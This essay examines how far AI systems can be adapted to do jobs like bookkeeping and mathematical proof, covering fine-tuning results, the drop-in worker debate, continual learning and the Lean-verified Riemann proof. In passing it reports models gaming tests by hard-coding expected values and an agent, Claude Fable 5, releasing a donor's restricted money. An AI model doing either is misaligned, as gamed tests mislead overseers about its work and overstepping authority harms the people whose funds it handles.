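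Fine-tuning the small model on the strong model's successful runs raised its score by 6.3 points in the original harness but lowered it by 14.9 points in the tailored one. The small model had copied the strong model's way of planning but could not carry it out. In one payroll audit, it found the right answer, then kept rechecking its work and never submitted the answer. Correcting only the steps where the small model went wrong worked better, but raised its score in the tailored harness by just 1.7 points.

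In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model in a simulated customer-support company. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's success rate on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tests outside the simulation, so some of what it learned carried over to other work. The researchers work for Surge AI, which builds training environments of this kind.

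### Would enough task data automate white-collar work?

In Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken argued that data on white-collar jobs is so valuable and so easy to collect that we should expect AI to automate them within five years. He thought this would hold even if AI progress stalled and people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would suffice with enough of the right data, and thought the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries for those jobs.

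The claim was that these jobs can be automated after a great deal of adaptation. This is true only if someone can gather the data and score success, and if the training is worth its cost.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience in four months. But 1,000 bookkeepers, each keeping one firm's books, would record only 4,000 monthly closes in that time, and few of those would include a fraud or a change of payroll software. Forethought thinks today's algorithms need a lot of data, and it expects a few months of recordings to be enough only after AI has invented a much more efficient way to learn, whereas Douglas and Bricken assume no such invention.

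Companies may also refuse to share their records. Forethought reports that AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. It suggests deals in which only the company can use the model trained on its records. Such deals would protect the company's secrets, but the model would learn from one firm instead of hundreds.

Patel is sceptical for another reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that labs would not need to train so many skills into models beforehand if the models could learn on the job as people do.

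Douglas attributed much of the difficulty to how hard it is to score success. Reinforcement learning had worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. People are poor judges of which answer is better, partly because they favour long ones. Models also learn to pass tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected values directly into their code.

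Accounts can balance and still contain errors, so bookkeeping is harder to check than it looks. The agent that checked the law firm's books reconciled them but missed the planted error, and training that rewarded reconciled accounts would have rewarded that result. Experts can write a marking scheme for each task, as they did for Mehta and colleagues, but their time adds to the cost.

Douglas suggested that long tasks may be easier to score, since anyone can see whether a business makes money. But a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from such a score, and a firm may not discover bad bookkeeping until an audit a year later.

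Suppose training an AI bookkeeper took 10,000 practice tasks, an invented number. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, the computing would cost $24 million. If creating the tasks cost as much again, the total would be $48 million. If all 1.6 million US bookkeeping clerks worked full time at the median wage, they would earn nearly $80 billion a year. Leaving aside running costs, the training would pay for itself by replacing about a thousand of them for one year. Even if it cost a hundred times as much, it would come to about 6% of that $80 billion.

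The cost of training is harder to justify for a job that only 500 people do, or for duties that exist at a single firm. Labs still seem willing to spend heavily. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments.

Cost therefore looks like a weak objection for large occupations, and the difficulty of scoring the work is a stronger one. The claim is most plausible for work that many people do in similar software and that others can check quickly, such as processing invoices. It is much less plausible where mistakes stay hidden for months or experts disagree about what a good result is.

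### What a failed test shows

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a test of learning unfamiliar games, then nearly tripled its score after a change of settings. A low score can reflect a weak model or weak adaptation of the model, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. Using one good harness for every model doesn't solve this, because *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, found that the better of two harnesses depended on the model.

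How much a failure matters depends on the claim being tested. If an AI bookkeeper has a login and clear instructions but still produces bad accounts, that is good evidence that the system isn't drop-in capable. It is weak evidence against the claim that the job can be automated after adaptation, since further adaptation might have succeeded.

Evidence against an in-principle claim can still build up. If several competent teams tried different techniques with the same model and budget and all failed in the same way, weak adaptation would become a less convincing explanation. Testers can also examine why an agent failed. An agent that can't open a document needs a better tool, while one that reads the document and draws the wrong conclusion may need a better model or more training. Most of the bookkeeping failures came from reasoning errors, so those agents probably wouldn't have succeeded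 with more tools, though a model trained specifically for bookkeeping might have done much better.

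## AI workers that need only accounts and instructions

Adapting a model takes expertise, and a building firm with twenty employees has no programmers. Such a firm can use AI as a bookkeeper only if a vendor has already adapted the model, or if the firm can set the system up as it would a new employee, with accounts and instructions.

### The drop-in remote worker

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an AI of the second kind in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. His "drop-in remote worker" would go through the same onboarding as a new human employee, message colleagues, use the company's software and spend weeks completing a large project alone. Aschenbrenner expected such systems to do nearly every job that people can do remotely. Drop-in capability is a narrower idea because it applies to one job at a time,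 so an AI could have it for bookkeeping but not for recruiting.

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had the raw ability to do a good part of many people's jobs but was "hobbled". *Unhobbling* means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it has. For years, people had language models answer maths problems immediately, without writing out any working. A person would usually fail a hard problem that way, and letting models write out their working raised their scores a great deal. Aschenbrenner also cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, completed 20%, and better training, tools and harnesses later raised that to nearly 40%.

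Unhobbling a model uses the same techniques that firms use to adapt a model to a job. But an AI company can unhobble a model once for all its customers, so they don't each have to do that work themselves.

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. His estimates run to the end of that year, so the forecast has about a year left. Developers have since reduced most of the limitations he listed, though long-term memory has changed least. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents work through dozens of steps with tools. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He still named unreliable computer use as an obstacle to deployment.

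No such AI worker existed by mid-2026, at least in bookkeeping. The agents that Benchek and colleagues tested had tools, time to reason and the documents they needed, yet they rarely completed one of the deliberately hard tasks without a mistake. They probably lacked some of the ability itself, not just the means of using it. A model was "hobbled" if a simple change raises its score at once, as two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but the word is misleading if only a great deal of new training helps. Aschenbrenner wrote that his error bars were large and that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots.

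### What a worker has to do that a test-taker doesn't

Someone sitting an exam gets a clear question and all the material needed to answer it. A bookkeeper at the building firm has to do several other things:

- *Find out what is wanted.* An owner who says "sort out the Henderson account" might want a reminder sent, a discount offered or a lawyer called.
- *Learn unwritten rules*, for instance that one supplier always gets paid early because he once helped the firm through a bad winter.
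- *Use ordinary software*, including an old payroll program that nobody designed for machines.
- *Remember across weeks.* A client who promised in March to pay in May needs a call in June.
- *Notice its own errors*, since no examiner marks the ledger.
- *Ask the right person.* The site manager knows whether the timber arrived, but the owner decides whether to pay for it.
- *Know when to stop*, both when the work is finished and when the next decision belongs to somebody else. Claude Fable 5 failed at this when it released a donor's restricted money.

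Patel (2025) proposed a task that needs nearly all of these: doing his small business's taxes. The AI would have to collect receipts from different websites, work out which were missing, email people for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. A test that supplied every receipt in a folder would remove most of the difficulty. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do this as well as a competent manager could in a week. By his account, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic expected it by the end of 2026.

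### How quickly must it start?

Sensible owners don't expect a new bookkeeper to close the books alone on the first morning. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and had read none of the company's documents. The same hire would be quite useful after a month. Patel told Amodei that employers often describe people who weren't much use for the first few months and later became extremely valuable. These remarks aren't measurements, but they make it unreasonable to demand more of a machine, so "at once" should mean no slower than a competent new employee.

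A comparison between an AI worker and a human hire has to include the time other people spend helping them. If the AI learns the job in a month but takes up half the owner's day, it counts as slower than a human hire who would have taken up an hour. The AI should also get only the kind of help a person would get, which rules out programming.

Calling a system drop-in capable is meant to tell firms what they can do with the staff they already have. A system that requires a firm to find a programmer therefore doesn't qualify, even though an afternoon of programming could be cheaper than a month of coaching. If it is cheaper, the firm should pay for the programming.

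The standard compares the quality of the AI's work after a week, a month and six months with what a new employee would have produced by then. The AI doesn't have to learn as people do. It might start with more knowledge of tax law than the firm's accountant and read ten years of invoices in its first hour.

A brilliant bookkeeper who woke up every morning with no memory of the job would beat any other new hire on the first day. In the third month she would still be making first-day mistakes, and somebody would have to correct them again. A five-minute correction repeated every working day takes about 21 hours a year, and twenty such corrections would take up a fifth of a full-time job. She would meet the standard in work with little to learn, such as copying invoices into a ledger, but not in a job where much of the value comes from knowing the firm.

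It is harder to judge a system that takes six months to engineer but that a vendor can then copy to every firm. As with Pilot's bookkeeping system, the finished product may be drop-in capable even though the general model behind it was not, provided that the second firm can start using it with only accounts and instructions. If every new customer needs two more weeks of an engineer's time, 7,000 customers would need about 280 years of it. A claim of drop-in capability therefore has to be about a particular product at a particular date, and should be checked against what happened at the later firms.

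Suppose a system does 95% of the job on its first day and never learns the rest. It isn't drop-in capable in that job, since the firm still needs a person. How much it changes the job depends on the missing 5%. If that part is easy to pick out, such as visits to the bank, one person could cover it for twenty firms. If it consists of unpredictable errors scattered through the accounts, somebody has to check everything, and the firm may save very little. Amodei made a similar distinction about programming. He had predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code, and he told Patel that people wrongly took this to mean that firms would need 90% fewer engineers, a claim he called "worlds apart" from his own.

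### Patel's argument from hiring

If AI systems are so capable, why do firms still use them for so little outside programming? A common answer is that new technology always takes a long time to spread. Patel rejects it, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and again in the interview with Amodei. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A digital worker with human-like abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and use whatever its other copies had learned. The firm would also avoid the usual gamble of hiring, where good and bad applicants are hard to tell apart, because it could order another copy of a model that had already proved itself.
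2. Firms hire people all the time in spite of the trouble, and pay them tens of trillions of dollars a year.
3. So if AI systems had human-like abilities, firms would soon be spending trillions of dollars a year on them.
4. Firms spend nothing like that.
5. So the models lack abilities that human workers have, and chief among these is *continual learning*, which means getting steadily better at a job by doing it.

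Patel overstates the fourth premise, but not by enough to make his opponents right. He put AI companies' revenue roughly ten thousand times below the wages of knowledge workers. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue alone had reached $9–10 billion in 2025, so the factor was a few thousand at most. Amodei also said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

The argument gives good reason to think that models lack *some* important ability. Amodei agrees on this point, and says AI companies don't yet have systems as capable as the ones he predicts. But we can't tell from slow sales which ability is missing. To identify it, Patel relies on other evidence, mainly his own attempts to use the models.

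Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These tasks are short and involve only text, so language models should be good at them. He rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

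Patel also describes a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are worth employing. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and no one could profitably build a separate training process for every small judgement in every workplace. If he is right, engineering done for one employer often won't transfer to the next, and vendors will be able to build one system and copy it everywhere less often than they hope.

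### Is it the model or the firm?

Amodei replied to the third premise by comparing large companies with start-ups. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is easy to set up, and developers at either could start using it equally quickly. But large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and senior managers have to justify the spending and then explain it to the people below them. Both can buy the same model, so a difference in the model's abilities can't explain the delay.

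This is good evidence that permissions and habit slow adoption, although it comes from a man who sells the product. It also weakens Patel's comparison with hiring. Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quotes, asks how skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. They arrive in countries that already have employment contracts, references and courts that can punish a bookkeeper for stealing. Even so, a foreign doctor may wait years for a licence. Employers have few such arrangements for AI, so an AI as capable as a human worker might still be harder to take on.

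But Amodei was describing delays of months. He thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after AI of the kind he predicts, and was sceptical that it could take five. Patel accepts that there would be a slight slowdown, but adds that if established companies turned such capable workers away, the AIs could start competing companies. Competition would make it more expensive to turn AI workers away, but it wouldn't remove every obstacle. A firm of AI bookkeepers, for example, would still need clients willing to hand over their bank logins.

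Patel's own business is a difficult case for anyone who blames the gap between capability and deployment entirely on firms. He is enthusiastic about AI, and a podcast is unlikely to have layers of managers to persuade, yet he still hired editors. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, answers that Patel has a "Skill Issue" and that his complaints apply only to people who aren't making full use of the technology. Miessler may be right, but if a hundred hours of practice isn't enough to get good work from the models, they aren't drop-in workers. An employer doesn't need a hundred hours of training to employ an editor. Miessler's objection better supports the claim that the editor's job can be automated after adaptation.

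### Why models don't learn on the job

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which its developer normally stops changing after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in the newsletter Transformer in early 2026, explained that telling a model it did well does not change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database.

Developers can't simply let the weights keep changing, because training on new material tends to overwrite earlier learning, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Two methods reduce it: mixing old material with the new, and training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The second method suits small updates better than large new skills.

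Some of Patel's critics think existing techniques can substitute for continual learning. Amodei mainly points to long *context*, the text a model can consider at once. He told Patel that a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human learning. A programmer might need six months to learn a large codebase, while a model reads it at the start of the task. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past work, and few other jobs have anything like it.

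A job might take millions of tokens of context. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which comes to roughly 6 million tokens over six months of 40-hour weeks. This estimate leaves out what the worker sees and hears, but most of what a bookkeeper thinks in six months isn't worth keeping. Transformer reported that the longest contexts held 1 to 2 million tokens, and Patel said that users find models get worse at handling very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem that companies can solve by training models on longer texts.

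Written notes take less room, but Patel objects that they leave out too much. He imagines teaching the saxophone through written notes alone. One student tries to play, fails and writes down what went wrong, then the next student reads the notes and tries, and so on. However good the notes become, nobody will play well the first time they pick up a saxophone. He repeated the point in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, and still thought that AIs couldn't do whole jobs as competently as people if they could pass only text files between sessions.

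The analogy suits some jobs much better than others. Playing an instrument is a bodily skill, and an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys may be almost as hard to write down. Much of what a bookkeeper learns about a firm would fit in a handover document, but it is hard to know what to include. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change. In *SkillsBench*, some agents also scored lower when they used instructions they had written themselves, though they wrote them before starting work.

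Developers could also retrain the model at regular intervals. In a comment on Patel's essay, a contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described fine-tuning a model every week, and later every day, on data increasingly drawn from real work. He called this a "janky" solution that better ones would replace. Combined with notes, it could cover a good deal, because the notes would hold Monday's correction until the next round of training turned it into a habit. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually.

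Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed Patel's diagnosis in another comment. He thinks people at work learn mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he sees both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought that something other than learning, often plain confusion, was holding the models back on most useful tasks.

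The bookkeeping results support Greenblatt on this last point. Those tasks didn't require an agent to remember anything from previous weeks, but the models of mid-2026 had trouble with them anyway, and reasoning errors caused most of the failures that the researchers examined. A lack of continual learning may still stop an AI from becoming a good video editor.

### Memory and learning in 2026

Vendors now sell AI agents as if they were staff. *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, 2026) describes "Digital Direct Reports", agents that each hold one role, such as recruiter or project manager, and work in the software that employees already use. These job titles are not evidence that the agents can do the jobs. In November, Salesforce gave its Agentforce Coworker a lasting conversation history and reusable skills, according to *Salesforce Expands Agentforce Coworker*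 (Frontier, 2026). These features save users from explaining everything again, but the conversation history is still a set of notes.

The start-up Trajectory goes further by changing the model itself. According to Inc. Russia, a customer connects an openly available model to its work applications, and the platform collects feedback and retrains the model automatically. The company says doctors and lawyers could improve their tools this way without programming. Greenblatt suggested that simple fine-tuning, with some reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's transcript problems if somebody made it easy to use. Trajectory appears to be selling roughly that, but Inc. Russia's article gives no measurements of how much customers' models improve.

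Research results on continual learning are more modest than the excitement about them. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that it forgets less when it learns something new. The publication Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several tests. But HOPE was tiny by current standards, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

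Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a method called Synapse to teach AI models new facts. They invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as elections and typhoons, so that the events could not be in any model's existing training data. In Synapse, a second model writes news articles, questions and sample answers about the events, and the first model is trained on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% using a competing method. The updated models were sometimes worse than an ordinary database search at giving exact figures, so an AI bookkeeper would still have to look up its numbers.

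In November 2026 a team from six American universities reported that a model had edited its own weights. The model received its weights, graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace without training tools. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the best result as a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on new problems. In that version of the experiment, the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions. The purpose of continual learning is to build on earlier gains, but these gains didn't accumulate because every session started again from the original weights. No other team had yet repeated the experiment.

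None of this is the "satisfying" solution to continual learning that Douglas had predicted for 2026, although AI companies may have unpublished methods. Amodei said in February that the problem had a good chance of being solved within one or two years, and that continual learning might not be necessary. In 2025, Patel estimated an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

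Even a working method might reach large employers first. A chip runs a model efficiently only when it handles many requests with the same weights, and Patel estimates that one large model needs more than 2,400 requests at a time. A big company with its own continually updated copy could generate that many. A single user with a private copy might pay over a hundred times as much for the same computing. The building firm would be in nearly the same position, unless what the AI learned about the firm could fit into a small set of weights added to a model that thousands of other firms also used.

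## How far AI can do a mathematician's proofs

AI has advanced further in proof than in any other part of a mathematician's job. Proof is also the easiest part to test, because a computer can now check many proofs step by step. In 2026, AI systems produced answers to several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. What these results show about automation depends on who chose the problem, how much a person helped, what the work cost and how anyone knows the answer is right.

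### Results from May to October

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one inch apart when n points are marked on a flat sheet of paper. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that even for the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Understanding AI describes the disproof as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

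In July, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). A counterexample is a map that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone with algebra software can check the determinant and the two points, without trusting the model or following a long argument.

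In September OpenAI claimed to have settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI used an unreleased version of its tools, ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel and spent $15 million.

The following month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, again from an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and retractions followed. Later reports give smaller totals, which the retractions may partly explain. The journalist Mehta counts 719 manuscripts in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. None of these totals is a success rate, because a company can publish its model's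 successes without reporting how many problems the model failed to solve.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for other experts and leave out steps that their readers can fill in. Referees have to fill them in, which gets harder as proofs get longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then had a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

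Lean, the language that most AI mathematics now uses, checks a proof in two stages. A large program translates the author's text, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the ones before. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author would write the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). Lean rejects that last step unless the author or an automatic tool supplies the rule that justifies it.

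A proof that Lean's kernel accepts can still rest on something unproven. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, points out that a proof's author can add an axiom, which assumes a fact instead of proving it, or leave a placeholder where part of the proof should be. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem proved is the one the author intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The kernel would accept a very short proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Only a person who read the definitions would notice that the proof showed nothing about primes. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this kind of reading takes far less work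 than checking a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes a line or two to state, but its proof fills hundreds of pages.

A formal proof does not guarantee that anybody understands why the theorem is true. The mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that he still slightly doubted. According to slides by Lean FRO (2026), a non-profit that develops the Lean language, Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it.

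### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is the sum of the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for a complex number s. Mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to values of s for which the series has no finite sum. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

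These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula of Gauss's gives about 78,627 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The hypothesis implies that, except for small x, the formula's error for the number of primes up to x is less than √x · ln x / (8π). For a million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129.

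Alpöge dates the serious work from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to a method of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had used the method on a simpler version of the hypothesis, which limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 12 and each solution counts three times, there are at most four solutions.

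Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two very different techniques that worked in a simplified problem, and that he found the right setting to try them on the real one. He and Claude then examined chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

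Alpöge writes that Claude made dozens of contributions like this and "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admits he has a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. By his timeline, the breakthrough came on 15 November, less than six weeks after he began.

Lean can check Alpöge's theorem, but not his account of who contributed what. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock market debut, a coincidence he called "horrible". Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, relaying the Washington Post, says it was unclear how much he and Claude had each contributed and how much computing they had used.

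He also used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published documents contain no procedure that an ordinary subscriber could repeat.

The steering may have mattered a great deal. Alpöge is a number theorist who had worked on related questions, and someone without that background might never have found the right setting. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the same computing budget and only the statement of the hypothesis.

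### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day the Lean community and the community around Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof in a joint statement. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

A week before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka goes through the answers for this one:

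- *Is the statement the right one?* Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the project that put it there, long before anyone had a proof. In words, it says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.
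- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented a rebuild on an isolated machine, which reproduced the exported proof byte for byte, all 61.5 billion bytes of it.
- *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition and found that they matched. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.
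- *Does it exploit a fault in Lean?* Lean's kernel has had bugs, so the checkers also ran programs that other people had written separately. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. One of these programs accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint (2026). The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, in case the original files contained malicious code. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

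Some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but Lean's own kernel had already accepted every file separately. The remaining risk is that several independently written programs share the same fault or that many experts have misread a one-line definition. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", which seems fair.

### The classical and generalised hypotheses

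The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann Hypothesis, which is about the zeta function. Alpöge also claims a proof of the *Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which extends it to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these to study primes that follow a pattern, such as those ending in 7.

His Lean files also include a proof of this. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland's checks covered five statements, some of them about the generalised hypothesis. The generalised result has therefore passed machine checks and is probably correct, but the certificate of 21 November doesn't cover it.

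It also doesn't extend to every L-function, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out. Alpöge expects his method to prove a still wider version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, but hasn't done so yet.

### Can anyone read the proof?

Many reports gave the length of the proof as 250,000 pages, and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* repeated this in December, after Alpöge had said the figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his description of the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He expects much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

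Another project gives a rough idea of how long the argument would be in ordinary pages. The start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, Alpöge's code would correspond to about 8,300 pages, and fewer if much of it is waste. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, says he thinks mathematicians working together could get the argument below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

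Datta reports that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. At the same rate, that much code would correspond to only 36 pages. Very compact code might explain the low figure, but the claim needs confirmation.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human yet understood it. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods, but by December no journal had published a complete human-readable account.

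This affects the $1 million prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which the institute published on 4 December, called the announcement historic but said that the institute's principles still concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

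Mathematicians can also read a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. It became public within hours of the announcement. The draft may be easier to follow than the AI proof, which is almost certainly correct but which nobody understands. Masullo says that his draft is incomplete and has gaps, so nobody knows yet whether it works. If he can fill the gaps, he will have shown that a mathematician could get this far on the problem without AI.

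### What AI can solve on a fixed budget

The Riemann proof shows what an expert and an unreleased model achieved together, but not how often a model succeeds alone or at what cost. The research group Epoch AI has better evidence on both from its FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them within a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

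One attempt at every problem would cost at most $20,400, or about $10,200 for each of the two solutions. If the five solutions include those two, the other three cost at least $66,000 each, so the cost per solution rose quickly after the easiest problems. All five together still cost less than 2% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on Navier-Stokes.

Solving only 2 problems out of 68 does much less harm in mathematics than it would in bookkeeping. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, the kernel rejects the failed ones and the user loses only the computing cost. A business owner using an AI bookkeeper with the same success rate would have to find the two correct sets of accounts among dozens of wrong ones. Repeated attempts are therefore far more useful in mathematics than in most office work, where no program can reliably pick out the right answer.

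A score below 100% on these 68 problems doesn't show that AI is worse than a mathematician at proving theorems. Nobody had solved any of them, so a mathematician given 72 hours for each would probably solve none. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same time to prove the same statements, chosen from the smaller results that a working mathematician needs every week.

### Applying the three claims to proof alone

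Suppose the work consists only of taking a precise statement that somebody else has chosen and proving or disproving it.

For a growing set of problems, this work is *automatable after adaptation*. The Erdős set is clearer evidence for this than the Riemann proof, because an outside group set the problems and the limits, and no expert found the promising approach first. However, 63 of the 68 problems remained unsolved after attempts costing more than $220,000.

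AI has also moved much faster than experts expected. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the even-odds date for AI solving a long-standing open problem was around 2050, but labs seem to have reached that milestone in 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was also suggesting 2050 for the Riemann Hypothesis about five weeks before Alpöge's announcement. A sceptic who rejects the Riemann proof because of Alpöge's steering would still have to explain away the other results.

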